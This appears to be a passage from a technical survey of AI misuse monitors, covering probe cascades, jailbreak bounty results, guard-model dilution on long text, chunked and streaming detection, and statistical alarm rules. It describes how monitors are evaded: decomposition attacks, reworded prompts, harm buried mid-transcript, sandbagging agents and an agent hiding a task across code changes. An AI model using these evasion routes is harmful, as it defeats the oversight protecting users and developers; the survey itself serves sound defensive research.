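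Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the Haiku-based classifier ranked attack attempts less similarly than two text classifiers did, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. A plausible reason is that the probe uses the guarded model's internal state, while the text classifiers use the words. A low correlation alone is weak evidence that combining them helps, since random scores would also correlate poorly with any classifier's. The better evidence is that the probe and the Haiku-based classifier together missed fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than the pair of text classifiers, which takes more compute. The team used the test data to choose the weights for combining scores, which makes the result look better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well.

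The probe has a weakness that the second stage helps to cover. It flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

### What the tests of four systems support

Anthropic ran the production system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, in which the system scores live exchanges without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges would have gone through.

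The table compares this system with its three predecessors. A vulnerability counts as serious if one attack method gets harmful answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Refusals in production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
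| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe with text classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The last system uses about one fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

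Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, which compares the production system's 0.05% with the 0.38 points in the 2025 paper. The drop is only about a third when measured against Anthropic's later version of the 2025 design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The production system also refused slightly more than the two systems just before it. These rates count every refusal, including correct ones, so they are an upper limit on the share of traffic refused by mistake, and they don't measure recall.

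The apparent steady progress in vulnerability rates is based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 events, too few to rank the three later systems with any confidence. If the production system were exactly as easy to break as the two-stage system before it, testers would find 1.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the rate of the oldest design, they would find one or none about 12% of the time.

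The move to exchange classifiers has better support. The three systems that use them had a combined 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If all four designs were equally strong, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear about 5% of the time. That calculation treats the vulnerabilities as independent, which probably overstates the evidence, because one skilled tester can find several.

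The test conditions also changed between systems. For the last two, Anthropic replaced half of the target questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and showed testers sample questions with their grading criteria. The extra information should have made attacks easier, so it probably made the newer systems' results look worse. The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifiers matter more than the model they guard.

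Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. They found no universal jailbreak, which here means a single method that gets answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. However, bounty programmes can miss such jailbreaks. The programme for the two-stage system also found none, but experts working outside it found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

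All of these counts depend on the language model grader described in the first section, and its errors can raise or lower them. Sharma and colleagues found in 2025 that many of the best-scoring reports had exploited the grader more than the classifiers, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that happened to meet many criteria. The team considered many of those answers much less useful to an attacker than their scores implied.

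### Staged monitors in use during 2026

By autumn 2026 Anthropic had extended the design to cybersecurity. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a probe that reads all of Fable's traffic and escalates anything it flags as related to cybersecurity. A language model classifier then decides whether to block, based on the probe's verdict and its own. The probe selects exchanges by topic, whereas the first stage of the January system selected suspicious ones. OpenAI had already selected by topic in its safeguards for GPT-5, which began with a fast classifier that checked only whether content was about biology, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

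When safeguards block Fable 5.1 from answering, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces. A false alarm therefore usually gives the user a somewhat worse answer rather than a refusal, which lets Anthropic set its thresholds more cautiously. Anthropic says it has done so, and that Fable 5.1's safeguards still block some harmless work, less often than those of Fable 5 at launch but more often than those of Claude Opus 5.

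How often users run into such blocks depends heavily on what they do, so a low flag rate on general traffic can hide a very high one among biologists. Anthropic said, in a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that more than 95% of early Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to the older model. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards reduced Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards in August, and in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) it reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches in its own tests.

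Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" its test of recall on harmful cybersecurity exchanges. This is a good result for the kinds of misuse in the test, but a saturated test cannot measure how often the classifiers miss new kinds. In a harder, outside test, the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve either attack or defence. The attacker got useful information on two of the 200 questions, both from the second group.

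Another firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak. It reported 11 possible breaks. On review, Anthropic judged that one was permitted work and that the other ten had split a task into requests that its policy allows one by one. In four of those ten, the testers ended up with a working exploit, each time with help from a weaker second model. An exchange classifier can connect a response to its prompt, but it cannot connect pieces of a task that never appear in the same conversation. (Anthropic has since released Claude Mythos 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews.)

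Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini and published more detailed error rates than either of the others, though only for a monitor that reads prompts. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with two thresholds. The probe passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash for a decision. This saves more computation than Anthropic's arrangement, because prompts the probe scores as clearly harmless or clearly harmful both skip the second stage. But when the probe is confidently wrong, its mistake reaches the user uncorrected.

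The error rates for the two components show why an overall accuracy figure is not enough:

| Prompts | Probe alone | Gemini 2.5 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short, unrelated to cybersecurity: false alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions: false alarms | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Direct requests for attacks: missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests that turn harmful over several turns: missed | 26% | 14% |
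| Requests that a model rewrote to avoid detection: missed | 42% | 21% |

The probe matches the much larger model on direct requests and raises fewer false alarms on harmless security questions, but it does far worse when someone has tried to hide the request. When the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, its weighted error was lower than that of either classifier alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. Sending Flash more prompts than the best setting did raised the error again, because each classifier gets some prompts right that the other gets wrong. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

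OpenAI also runs monitors that do not delay the response. According to OpenAI's developer guide *GPT-6 Astra*, its systems watch that model asynchronously for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what its developers intend, and trigger alerts when necessary. An asynchronous check can take longer and use a stronger model than a check that runs before the response reaches the user, but the output may already have had its effect by the time the alert arrives.

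## Long text: reading it whole or in windows

Most of the monitors described so far judged responses of a few hundred words, but agents and reasoning models write far more. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026) reports that the transcript of a coding agent, which records its messages, its commands and their results, often runs past 500,000 tokens. An operator can give a monitor the whole text, if it fits in the monitor's context window, or only parts of it. A short harmful passage is easy to miss in a very long text. It stands out in a short excerpt, but the excerpt won't show harm that depends on several distant passages together.

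### Ways to cover a long text

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor partly by its view (the part of the text it sees) and its cadence (when it gives a score). The table shows the main combinations for an output of 10,000 tokens, using a window of 4,096 tokens for the partial readings.

| What the monitor reads | Calls | Tokens read | What it cannot see |
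|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, once, at the end | 1 | 10,000 | Nothing, but short passages are a small share of the text |
| The beginning only | 1 | 4,096 | The last 5,904 tokens |
| The end only | 1 | 4,096 | The first 5,904 tokens |
| Separate windows | 3 | 10,000 | Links between windows, and passages cut in two at a border |
| Overlapping windows, 2,048 tokens apart | 4 | 16,144 | Links between distant passages |
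| The growing prefix, every 2,048 tokens | 5 | 30,480 | At each check, whatever comes later |

The overlapping windows in the table follow *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard model from the company Astroware AI that classifies prompts. Its window holds 4,096 tokens and moves forward 2,048 tokens at a time, a distance known as the stride. For a text of n tokens, a window of w and a stride of s, the number of passes is

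1 + ⌈(n − w) / s⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 10,000 this gives 1 + ⌈2.88⌉ = 4. Neighbouring windows share 2,048 tokens, so any passage up to that length appears complete in at least one of them. Separate windows save a pass but can split a harmful instruction so that neither half looks harmful.

Reading only the beginning of an output saves compute and is reasonable when harmful content usually appears early. A later section describes a judge that read just the first 2,000 tokens. However, a monitor that does this will miss harmful content that appears only after the part it reads.

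A monitor that rereads the growing prefix at each check has all the context so far and can raise an alarm before the output ends. But the total amount of text it reads grows quickly. Checking a 500,000-token transcript every 2,048 tokens takes 245 calls that read about 62 million tokens in total, 123 times the length of the transcript. Overlapping windows need almost the same number of calls but read only about one million tokens. A monitor that keeps its earlier computation, as Qwen3Guard-Stream does, avoids most of the rereading.

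An operator can also let one model choose what another reads. One monitor that Pramod and colleagues tested makes two calls for each of the agent's messages. In the first call, a model quotes passages from the whole prefix, and in the second, a model scores only those quotes. The second model therefore reads a short text, but the first still has to find the right passages in a long one.

### Dilution in guard models

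Dilution is the loss of detection when a harmful passage makes up a small share of the text a monitor reads. A 200-word harmful passage is 0.6% of a 32,768-word text, about 10% of a 2,048-word window, and 78% of a 256-word window.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured how much this matters. They took short prompts and responses with known labels from 17 safety test sets and placed each one inside neutral text from English Wikipedia. To make sure the filler was harmless, they dropped any piece that any of a group of guard models flagged. The texts had eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words, with the labelled passage at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. The set contains 30,400 texts, of which 58% are harmful. They ran 13 guard models on it, two of them in both strict and loose mode, for 15 settings in total.

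Recall averaged 76.0% at 256 words and 25.1% at 32,768 words, counting the two Qwen3Guard models in strict mode only. Over all 15 settings it fell by about the same amount, 50 points. The false alarm rate fell too, in 11 of the 15 settings and by 1.3 points on average. Most guards therefore became more permissive as the text grew, though the average hides large differences:

| Guard model | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 4,096 words | Recall, 32,768 words | False alarms, 256 words | False alarms, 32,768 words |
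|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard (20 billion parameters) | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 15.3% | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 16.3% | 43.1% |

WildGuard and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard score nearly the same on short text but are almost 69 points apart on the longest. WildGuard's score drops partly because it often fails to give a readable verdict. At 32,768 words, about 40% of its outputs had none, and Chen and colleagues counted each of those as an error, which also raised its false alarm rate. An operator would notice missing verdicts. Llama Guard 3's failure is harder to notice because it always gives a valid answer, and that answer is nearly always "safe".

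A long text differs from a short one both in its length and in the share that is harmful. To separate the two effects, the team built a control that fills the entire text with copies of the harmful passage. With length alone changed in this way, recall fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, a drop of about 18 points, compared with 51 points for length and dilution together. This suggests that dilution is the main cause. However, a guard that detects harmful content well at the beginning of a text but poorly in the middle will still find a passage that is repeated throughout, so some of the 33-point difference may come from position.

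In the responses, guards did best at every length when the harmful passage came first. The advantage of the two ends over the middle grew from 0.1 points at 256 words to 17.9 points at 16,384 words. This is a problem for monitoring outputs, because when a response starts well and turns harmful later, the harm is where guards perform worst.

Chen and colleagues traced the loss inside six of the guards. When a language model computes a token, it distributes a fixed amount of attention over the text before it, so more attention for one part means less for the rest. Suppose a text of n words contains k harmful ones, and each harmful word receives σ times as much attention as a neutral one. The harmful passage then receives a share of

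A = σk / (σk + n − k)

With k = 200 and σ = 50, that share is 84% in a 2,048-word text and 23% in a 32,768-word text, even though the guard distinguishes the harmful words equally well in both. Real guards also attend to their instructions, so the actual shares are lower. In the six guards, attention to the harmful passage at the verdict fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest texts. The score for "unsafe" minus the score for "safe" also fell, and in several guards it often dropped below zero, which changes the verdict to "safe".

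Two interventions support this account. The first hid everything except the harmful passage from the guard, which raised recall on texts of 8,192 words and more from 47.8% to 70.2%. Showing it only an equal amount of filler lowered recall to 24.0%, so shortening the text does not help unless the harmful passage remains. In the second, Chen and colleagues changed attention heads, the units inside a model that each distribute attention separately. They picked the 5% of heads that focused most consistently on harmful passages and multiplied their attention to the passage by eight. Recall rose by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads did not help. The gain is small compared with the recall lost on long texts, so those heads explain only part of the loss.

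The test is somewhat artificial, because few harmful responses are surrounded by unrelated encyclopedia text. Recall was 2 to 4 points higher when the filler was on the same topic as the passage. But recall fell with every kind of filler the team tried. The average recall of the six guards fell from 68.7% to 27.3% with real chat conversations as filler, and from 83.7% to 49.0% with source code.

### Guard models reading in chunks

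If dilution is the problem, smaller windows should help. Chen and colleagues tested a method they call chunked detection, which cuts a text into separate pieces of equal length, runs the guard on each, and flags the whole text if the guard flags any piece. The table gives averages for the six guards on texts of 32,768 words.

| Chunk size | Guard calls | F1 | False alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
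| Whole text | 1 | 40.2 | 16% | 29% |
| 512 words | 64 | 77.5 | 35% | about 79% |
| 256 words | 128 | 78.1 | 45% | about 85% |
| 128 words | 256 | 77.4 | 58% | about 90% |
| 64 words | 512 | 76.1 | 75% | about 95% |

(The recall figures for chunks follow from the F1, the false alarm rate and the 58% share of harmful texts, treating the six guards as one, so they are approximate.)

Chunking recovers most of the lost recall. F1, the measure the paper emphasises, hardly distinguishes the four chunk sizes. A monitor that flagged everything would have an F1 of 73, because so many texts in the set are harmful. The gap between recall and the false alarm rate is more informative. It is 13 points for the whole text, about 44 for chunks of 512 words and about 20 for chunks of 64 words. By that measure, the largest chunks did best, and still larger ones might do better.

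False alarms rise because each additional chunk is another chance for one, a problem the next section discusses. Even the best setting in the table stops about a third of harmless texts, which would be unacceptable in a live service. However, test designers wrote many of the harmless passages in this set to look suspicious, and the guards flagged about 14% of harmless texts at 256 words.

Chen and colleagues recommend a more selective version, which runs the guard on the whole text first and keeps any "unsafe" verdict. Otherwise, it looks up the best chunk size for a text of that length, with separate entries for prompts and responses. Sometimes the best choice is not to chunk. Across all lengths, this raised the average F1 from 64.9 to 82.0, but also raised the false alarm rate from 16.9% to 29.4%. It processed 1.4 to 2.9 times as many tokens as a single reading.

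The same method raised F1 from 53.6 to 76.0, with no increase in false alarms, on a set of long responses made by padding an existing test of reasoning-model outputs. It mainly helped guards that had performed poorly on long text. Across five test sets, the average score of NVIDIA's two Nemotron guards rose by 40 points, Qwen3Guard's rose by less than 2, and PolyGuard's did not rise.

An alternative keeps the text whole and sharpens the attention of the selected heads, which puts more weight on the parts that already stand out. It gained 12.6 points on average, compared with 21.8 for chunking, and added fewer false alarms (21.9% on the main set). It requires access to the guard's internals, so it can't be used with a closed model.

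### Frontier judges on agent transcripts

Guard models are small, and their developers train them mostly on short text. Large general models can take in a million tokens, so they might do better on long text. Martin and Roger tested three that were at the frontier in early 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They prompted each model to judge whether a coding agent had done anything harmful, and adjusted the prompt's wording until the model flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts.

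One of their tests used transcripts in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall. The judges missed this 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens of harmless work came first. A judge whose miss rate rose thirtyfold can have missed at most about 3% of cases in the short version, so a nearly perfect score on short transcripts did not predict how well it would do on long ones. In another test, the researchers added a plainly malicious command to a real transcript, such as one that sends the user's data to an outside address. No judge caught all of these commands in long transcripts either.

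Like the guard models, the judges had the most trouble detecting an episode in the middle of the text. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the firewall episode and 100,000 after it, a judge without extended reasoning caught only 5% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning caught far more. More reasoning usually helped in the other tests too, but GPT-5.4 gained nothing from it when the harmless text came first.

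Martin and Roger also tried running the judge repeatedly on the growing transcript. This helped because each harmful action was then near the end of the text in at least one check. More frequent checks helped more but cost more to run. A reminder to look for malicious actions, inserted after every tool call, helped the judge catch the obvious commands, but it didn't help with the firewall episodes when each had 300,000 harmless tokens on both sides. Fine-tuning an older model, GPT-4.1, on synthetic examples improved its results on similar examples, but the improvement hardly carried over to the firewall test.

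Newer models have since replaced all three judges and may do better. The size of the effect also differs greatly between models of the same generation. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns, with the decisive information at the midpoint. As sessions grew longer, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 percentage points, while the other five monitors stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. Results on short sessions did not indicate which monitors would fail, so an operator has to test each candidate at the session lengths expected in use.

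Splitting a transcript can also help a general model. In a small experiment, GPT-4.1 mini judged 553 agent transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens from MALT, a dataset built by the evaluation group METR. In 293 of them the agent behaved normally. In the rest it sandbagged, or performed below its ability, usually because a prompt told it to. The judge scored each transcript from 0 to 100, once as a whole and once in chunks of 20 messages, with the highest chunk score taken as the transcript's score.

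Among agents that deliberately solved only part of a problem, chunked reading caught about 93% of the cases that whole reading had missed. It caught 86% of such cases for agents imitating a weaker model and 45% for agents that refused to work. It raised no false alarms and missed only one case that whole reading had caught.

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4.1 mini retrieved a planted fact from a million tokens without error, so the size of its context window was not the obstacle. Retrieving a fact is easier than noticing that something is wrong without being told what to look for. Splitting the text into chunks did not help with two other kinds of sandbagging, where the judge caught none of 70 cases whether it read the text whole or in chunks. The judge apparently did not recognise the behaviour at all in those cases, which a smaller window cannot fix.

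### Longer windows that cause more rejections

In the tests so far, longer text mostly made monitors miss more. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, found a case where longer text made them reject more. They studied judges that approve or reject an agent's actions before the agent takes them, and asked how many actions a judge should review in one call.

A fair comparison of window lengths must change only the length. Han and colleagues therefore built pairs of plans they call twin prefixes. They copied a correct plan and replaced one action in the copy with a wrong one that the system would still accept, such as cancelling another customer's order. The judge saw each twin in a separate call, in windows of one, two, three, five and eight actions that always ended with the action that differed.

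The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on plans for a shop's customer service agent. The last column shows the average number of tokens per action in a call. Each call uses about 655 fixed tokens plus 135 per action.

| Actions per call | Wrong plans rejected | Correct plans rejected | Difference | Tokens per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 34.6 points | 790 |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 60.2 points | 463 |
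| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 34.7 points | 353 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 10.8 points | 266 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.5 points | 217 |

At eight actions per call, the judge rejects nearly everything, so its verdict carries almost no information, even though this setting looks best on price and wrong plans rejected. Han and colleagues tested six judges on these plans and on programs that operate several apps. The difference between the rejection rates for wrong and correct ones was always largest at one or two actions per call. Claude Opus 4.8 was nearly perfect on single shop actions, with a difference of 95 points, but at eight actions it rejected every plan. The shop test had only 31 correct plans, so small differences in the share of them rejected mean little, but a rise from 6 rejections to 29 is large.

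The main cause of the extra rejections was missing information. Dilution would have made the judge reject less. When a judge reviews eight planned actions together, it cannot see the results of the first seven because the agent has not yet carried them out. It may be unable to confirm, for example, that an order number in the last step belongs to the right customer. When Han and colleagues supplied the results from recorded runs, the share of correct shop plans rejected at eight actions fell from 93.5% to 29.0%. When they added the same amount of meaningless text instead, the share was 96.8%. For the app programs, supplying the results removed only 38% of the increase, and the rest has no clear explanation.

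A monitor that reads a finished response doesn't have this gap in its information, so this rise in rejections should be weaker there. Another of the team's findings applies more directly to such a monitor. The smallest judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, caught 100% of wrong actions when they came last in a window of eight, but only 23.7% when they came fourth. Eight actions total little more than a thousand tokens, so a weak judge can overlook the middle of even a short text.

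Combining the verdicts from five window sizes did not help either. When a rejection at any size was enough to reject the plan, Llama 3.3 rejected every correct plan. A majority vote gave a difference of 27 points, less than half the difference from the two-action window alone.

### Harm spread over several windows

The evidence favours windows small enough that a harmful passage fills much of the window, but large enough to include the context needed to interpret it. Such windows work when the harm is in one place, as it was in nearly all the tests above. Those tests therefore could not show how much small windows miss when the harm is spread through the text.

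*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice it receives. A monitor that reads small windows of text separately can't detect a breach of this rule. The window containing the invoice doesn't show whether the company paid months later, and the later windows don't show that a payment was due.

Reading the whole log in one go is not a reliable answer. In controlled experiments, Alamdari and colleagues found that language models became markedly less accurate as the related events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. Their alternative is to divide the work. A language model reads each step and records only which events occurred, such as "invoice received" or "invoice paid". An ordinary program then checks the sequence of events against the rule, which someone has written in temporal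 logic:

□(received → ◇paid)

The box means "always" and the diamond means "eventually". When an invoice arrives, the program records an open obligation and keeps the record until the payment appears, so the distance between the two events no longer matters. Small models that labelled events this way matched or outperformed frontier models that judged the log directly.

The method needs rules that can be stated exactly in advance, so it suits company procedures better than a broad ban on harmful content. It also cannot establish that the invoice rule was broken while the log is still growing, because the payment may still come, so a live monitor would need a deadline in the rule.

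A user can deliberately split a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent, which Pramod and colleagues call a decomposition attack. Their benchmark contains 582 such cases, each with three to thirteen requests and typically seven. In a harder version, they inserted a harmless request into about half of the gaps between requests. This adds three requests to a typical case, so a window that covers seven requests would no longer hold all the pieces of the attack.

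Monitors in this benchmark distinguished harmful transcripts from harmless ones well, and those that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on decomposition attacks. But the monitors were poor at flagging harm at the right time. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as timely if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal, a median of 10 messages. Earlier alarms interrupt work that is still harmless, and later ones come too late to prevent the harm.

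Giving a monitor more history is not always enough to detect harm that builds up slowly. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over a series of code changes. Monitors that were only given more of the earlier changes missed it. The one that caught it kept a record of suspicious signs and updated it with each new change, so it could read a little at a time without losing what came before.

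## Turning a stream of scores into an alarm

A monitor that reads an output in windows, or rescores it as it grows, produces many scores but has to make one decision. The simplest rule flags the whole output if any score crosses the threshold. The chunked guards in the previous section used this rule, and *NExT-Guard* evaluates streaming monitors with it.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags a share p of safe windows, and its errors in different windows are independent. A safe output of n windows passes only if every window passes, which has probability (1 − p)^n. The false alarm rate for the whole output is therefore

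1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1%, a safe reasoning trace of 20,000 tokens has a false alarm rate of 9.6% if the monitor splits it into ten separate windows of 2,000 tokens. If each window overlaps half of the one before, there are 19 windows and the rate is 17.4%. To keep the rate for the whole trace at 1%, the operator would need a p of about 0.1% with ten windows and 0.05% with 19. Monitors that score every token need an even lower p. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, calculates that a 1% rate per response requires a rate of about 0.01% per token when responses have around 120 tokens.

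In practice, window scores are correlated, because overlapping windows share text and a safe answer about a sensitive subject may look suspicious throughout. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that the false-alarm rate for the whole output lies between p and np however the errors are related, which for 19 windows is between 1% and 19%. The rate is lowest when the same 1% of outputs cause a false alarm in every window, and highest when no output causes more than one. Errors that tend to occur together bring the rate below the formula's value, so 17.4% is probably too high for overlapping windows. To get the actual figure, an operator has to run the monitor on whole safe outputs and count how many trigger an alarm.

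### Rules that combine several scores

One remedy is to average recent scores, as Anthropic's probe does, so that one odd score rarely causes an alarm. But averaging can also hide a short harmful passage. If one window scores 0.95 and the four before it each score 0.05, the average is 0.23, well below a threshold of 0.5. Averaging works best when harmful passages are at least as long as the span of text being averaged.

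Another remedy is to require several flags, as Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor do. With p = 1%, the chance of at least two false flags in ten independent windows is 0.4%, compared with 9.6% for at least one. The benefit is smaller with half-overlapping windows, because one misleading passage can fall inside two neighbouring windows and trigger a flag in both. Requiring two flags also lowers recall. If harm fills two windows and the monitor flags each with a probability of 80%, independently, it catches 96% of such outputs when one flag is enough and 64% when two are required. The two-flag rule also misses almost all outputs whose harm fits in a single window.

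The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, comes from quality control. It adds up evidence over time and discards it when the text looks safe again:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k), starting from S_0 = 0

x_t is the latest score, k is a reference value, and the alarm sounds when S_t reaches a threshold h. Itkin uses a classifier's log-odds as the score and sets k halfway between the average for good text and the average for bad text. Suppose those averages are −3 and +1, so k = −1, and let h = 4. Starting from 0, a single score of 1.5 raises the sum to 2.5, and two ordinary scores of −3 bring it back to 0. Consecutive scores of 0, 1 and 1.5 raise it to 1, 3 and 5.5, which sets off the alarm even though none of them would have done so alone.

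*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses CUSUM to detect when a reasoning model has settled on an answer. It gives the classical result that the average wait for a false alarm is at least e^h steps if the steps are independent and each adds the exact log-likelihood ratio (the logarithm of how many times more likely the observation is after the change than before it). With h = 4.6, that minimum is about 100 windows. If false alarms came at a steady rate of one per 100 windows, nearly 10% of safe ten-window outputs would have one.

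Itkin measured how much CUSUM helps detect where a response starts to hallucinate, that is, to state things its source material does not support. The test set had 2,700 responses, 943 of them with hallucinations, and Itkin set the detectors to average 100 tokens between false alarms. Among the hallucinations it caught, a linear classifier that judged each token separately took an average of 31 tokens to react. A nonlinear classifier took 18, and adding CUSUM to it reduced this to 13, so the better classifier saved 13 tokens and CUSUM saved another 5. The fastest detector, a recurrent network with CUSUM, took 11.5 tokens but caught only 24% of the hallucinations, while the nonlinear classifier without CUSUM caught 40%. Because the average delay includes only caught hallucinations, a detector can look fast if it misses the ones that take longer to detect.

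### Tests that stay valid at every step

A conventional statistical test limits the rate of false alarms only if it is run once. Someone who repeats the test after every window and stops at the first alarming result will get false alarms more often than the test's stated rate. Sequential tests avoid this by using an e-process, a running measure of evidence that stays valid no matter how often people check it.

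Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, explain the idea as a betting game. A gambler starts with $1 and bets, window by window, against the hypothesis that the output is safe. The rules make every bet fair or unfavourable if the hypothesis is true, so the gambler can't expect to profit from a safe output, whenever the game stops. Ville's inequality turns this into a limit on false alarms:

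P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α, if the output is safe

To keep the false alarm rate at or below 1%, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $100. This bound holds for an output of any length.

Suppose a monitor flags 1% of safe windows and 40% of harmful ones, independently. A fair bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.40/0.01 = 40 after a flag and by 0.60/0.99 = 0.61 after a window without one. For safe windows, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 40 + 0.99 × 0.61, or 1. A flag in the first window raises the wealth from $1 to $40, which is too little to trigger an alarm, and a second flag raises it to $1,600. But after ten windows without a flag, less than one cent is left and it takes three flags in a row to trigger the alarm, so a long harmless opening makes this test slower to react.

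CUSUM avoids that delay because its sum can't fall below zero. In the betting game, this means topping the gambler's wealth back up to $1 whenever it drops below that. The top-ups also remove the guarantee, since a gambler with endless free money will eventually reach $100 by luck. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) combines the two methods to detect failing reasoning traces and acknowledges this problem. Its measured false alarm rate was about 20%, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. An earlier run had set the reference value below the average score of healthy traces, and the monitor raised an alarm on 93% to 95% of outputs.

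An exact e-process has practical drawbacks too. The threshold of 1/α covers outputs of unlimited length, so it is stricter than necessary for short ones. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a lower threshold is enough if the operator fixes a maximum length in advance. The bets also depend on how likely each sequence of scores is for safe and for unsafe outputs, which nobody knows exactly. In *E-valuator* (2025), Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues estimate the ratio of these probabilities with a separate classifier for each step. Ville's guarantee does not strictly hold with estimated ratios, so they recommend setting the threshold from data.

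### One threshold for the whole output

An operator can set a threshold from data without modelling how scores behave over time. The operator runs the monitor on outputs known to be safe, records the most suspicious score in each, and chooses a threshold that few of these scores cross. Because each recorded score is the most suspicious in a whole output, the threshold already reflects how the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of scores and how those scores are correlated.

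Schirmer and colleagues do this with conformal risk control, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. Their alarm sounds the first time the score, a probability of "safe", falls below λ. They choose

λ̂ = max{ λ : n/(n + 1) · R̂(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε }

where n is the number of safe calibration outputs, R̂(λ) is the share of them that would set off an alarm at any step, and ε is the target. The formula picks the highest λ, and so the highest recall, that keeps the corrected false alarm rate within the target.

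If k of the n safe outputs set off an alarm, the condition becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε. The added 1 accounts for the next safe output, which the operator hasn't seen. If that output comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1, so it has a chance of 1/(n + 1) of being the most suspicious of all. Even with k = 0, the condition therefore requires

n ≥ 1/ε − 1

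Setting an alarm threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate requires at least 99 safe outputs. A rate of 0.05%, the share of production traffic that Anthropic's newest published system flags, requires at least 1,999. With fewer outputs, the only threshold that meets the target is one that never triggers an alarm.

The threshold has to be the same at every step, or at least calibrated on whole outputs. *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated video, points out that a separate 1% threshold for each prefix length would let false alarms accumulate again.

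The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With exactly 99 outputs, there is a 37% chance that the threshold's actual false alarm rate is above 1%. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter variant, which keeps the rate within the target ε for all but a small share δ of calibration sets. Any such method needs at least log δ / log(1 − ε) safe outputs. For a 5% target with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), Gao puts the minimum at 59. At the same confidence, the formula gives 299 for a 1% target and 5,990 for 0.05%.

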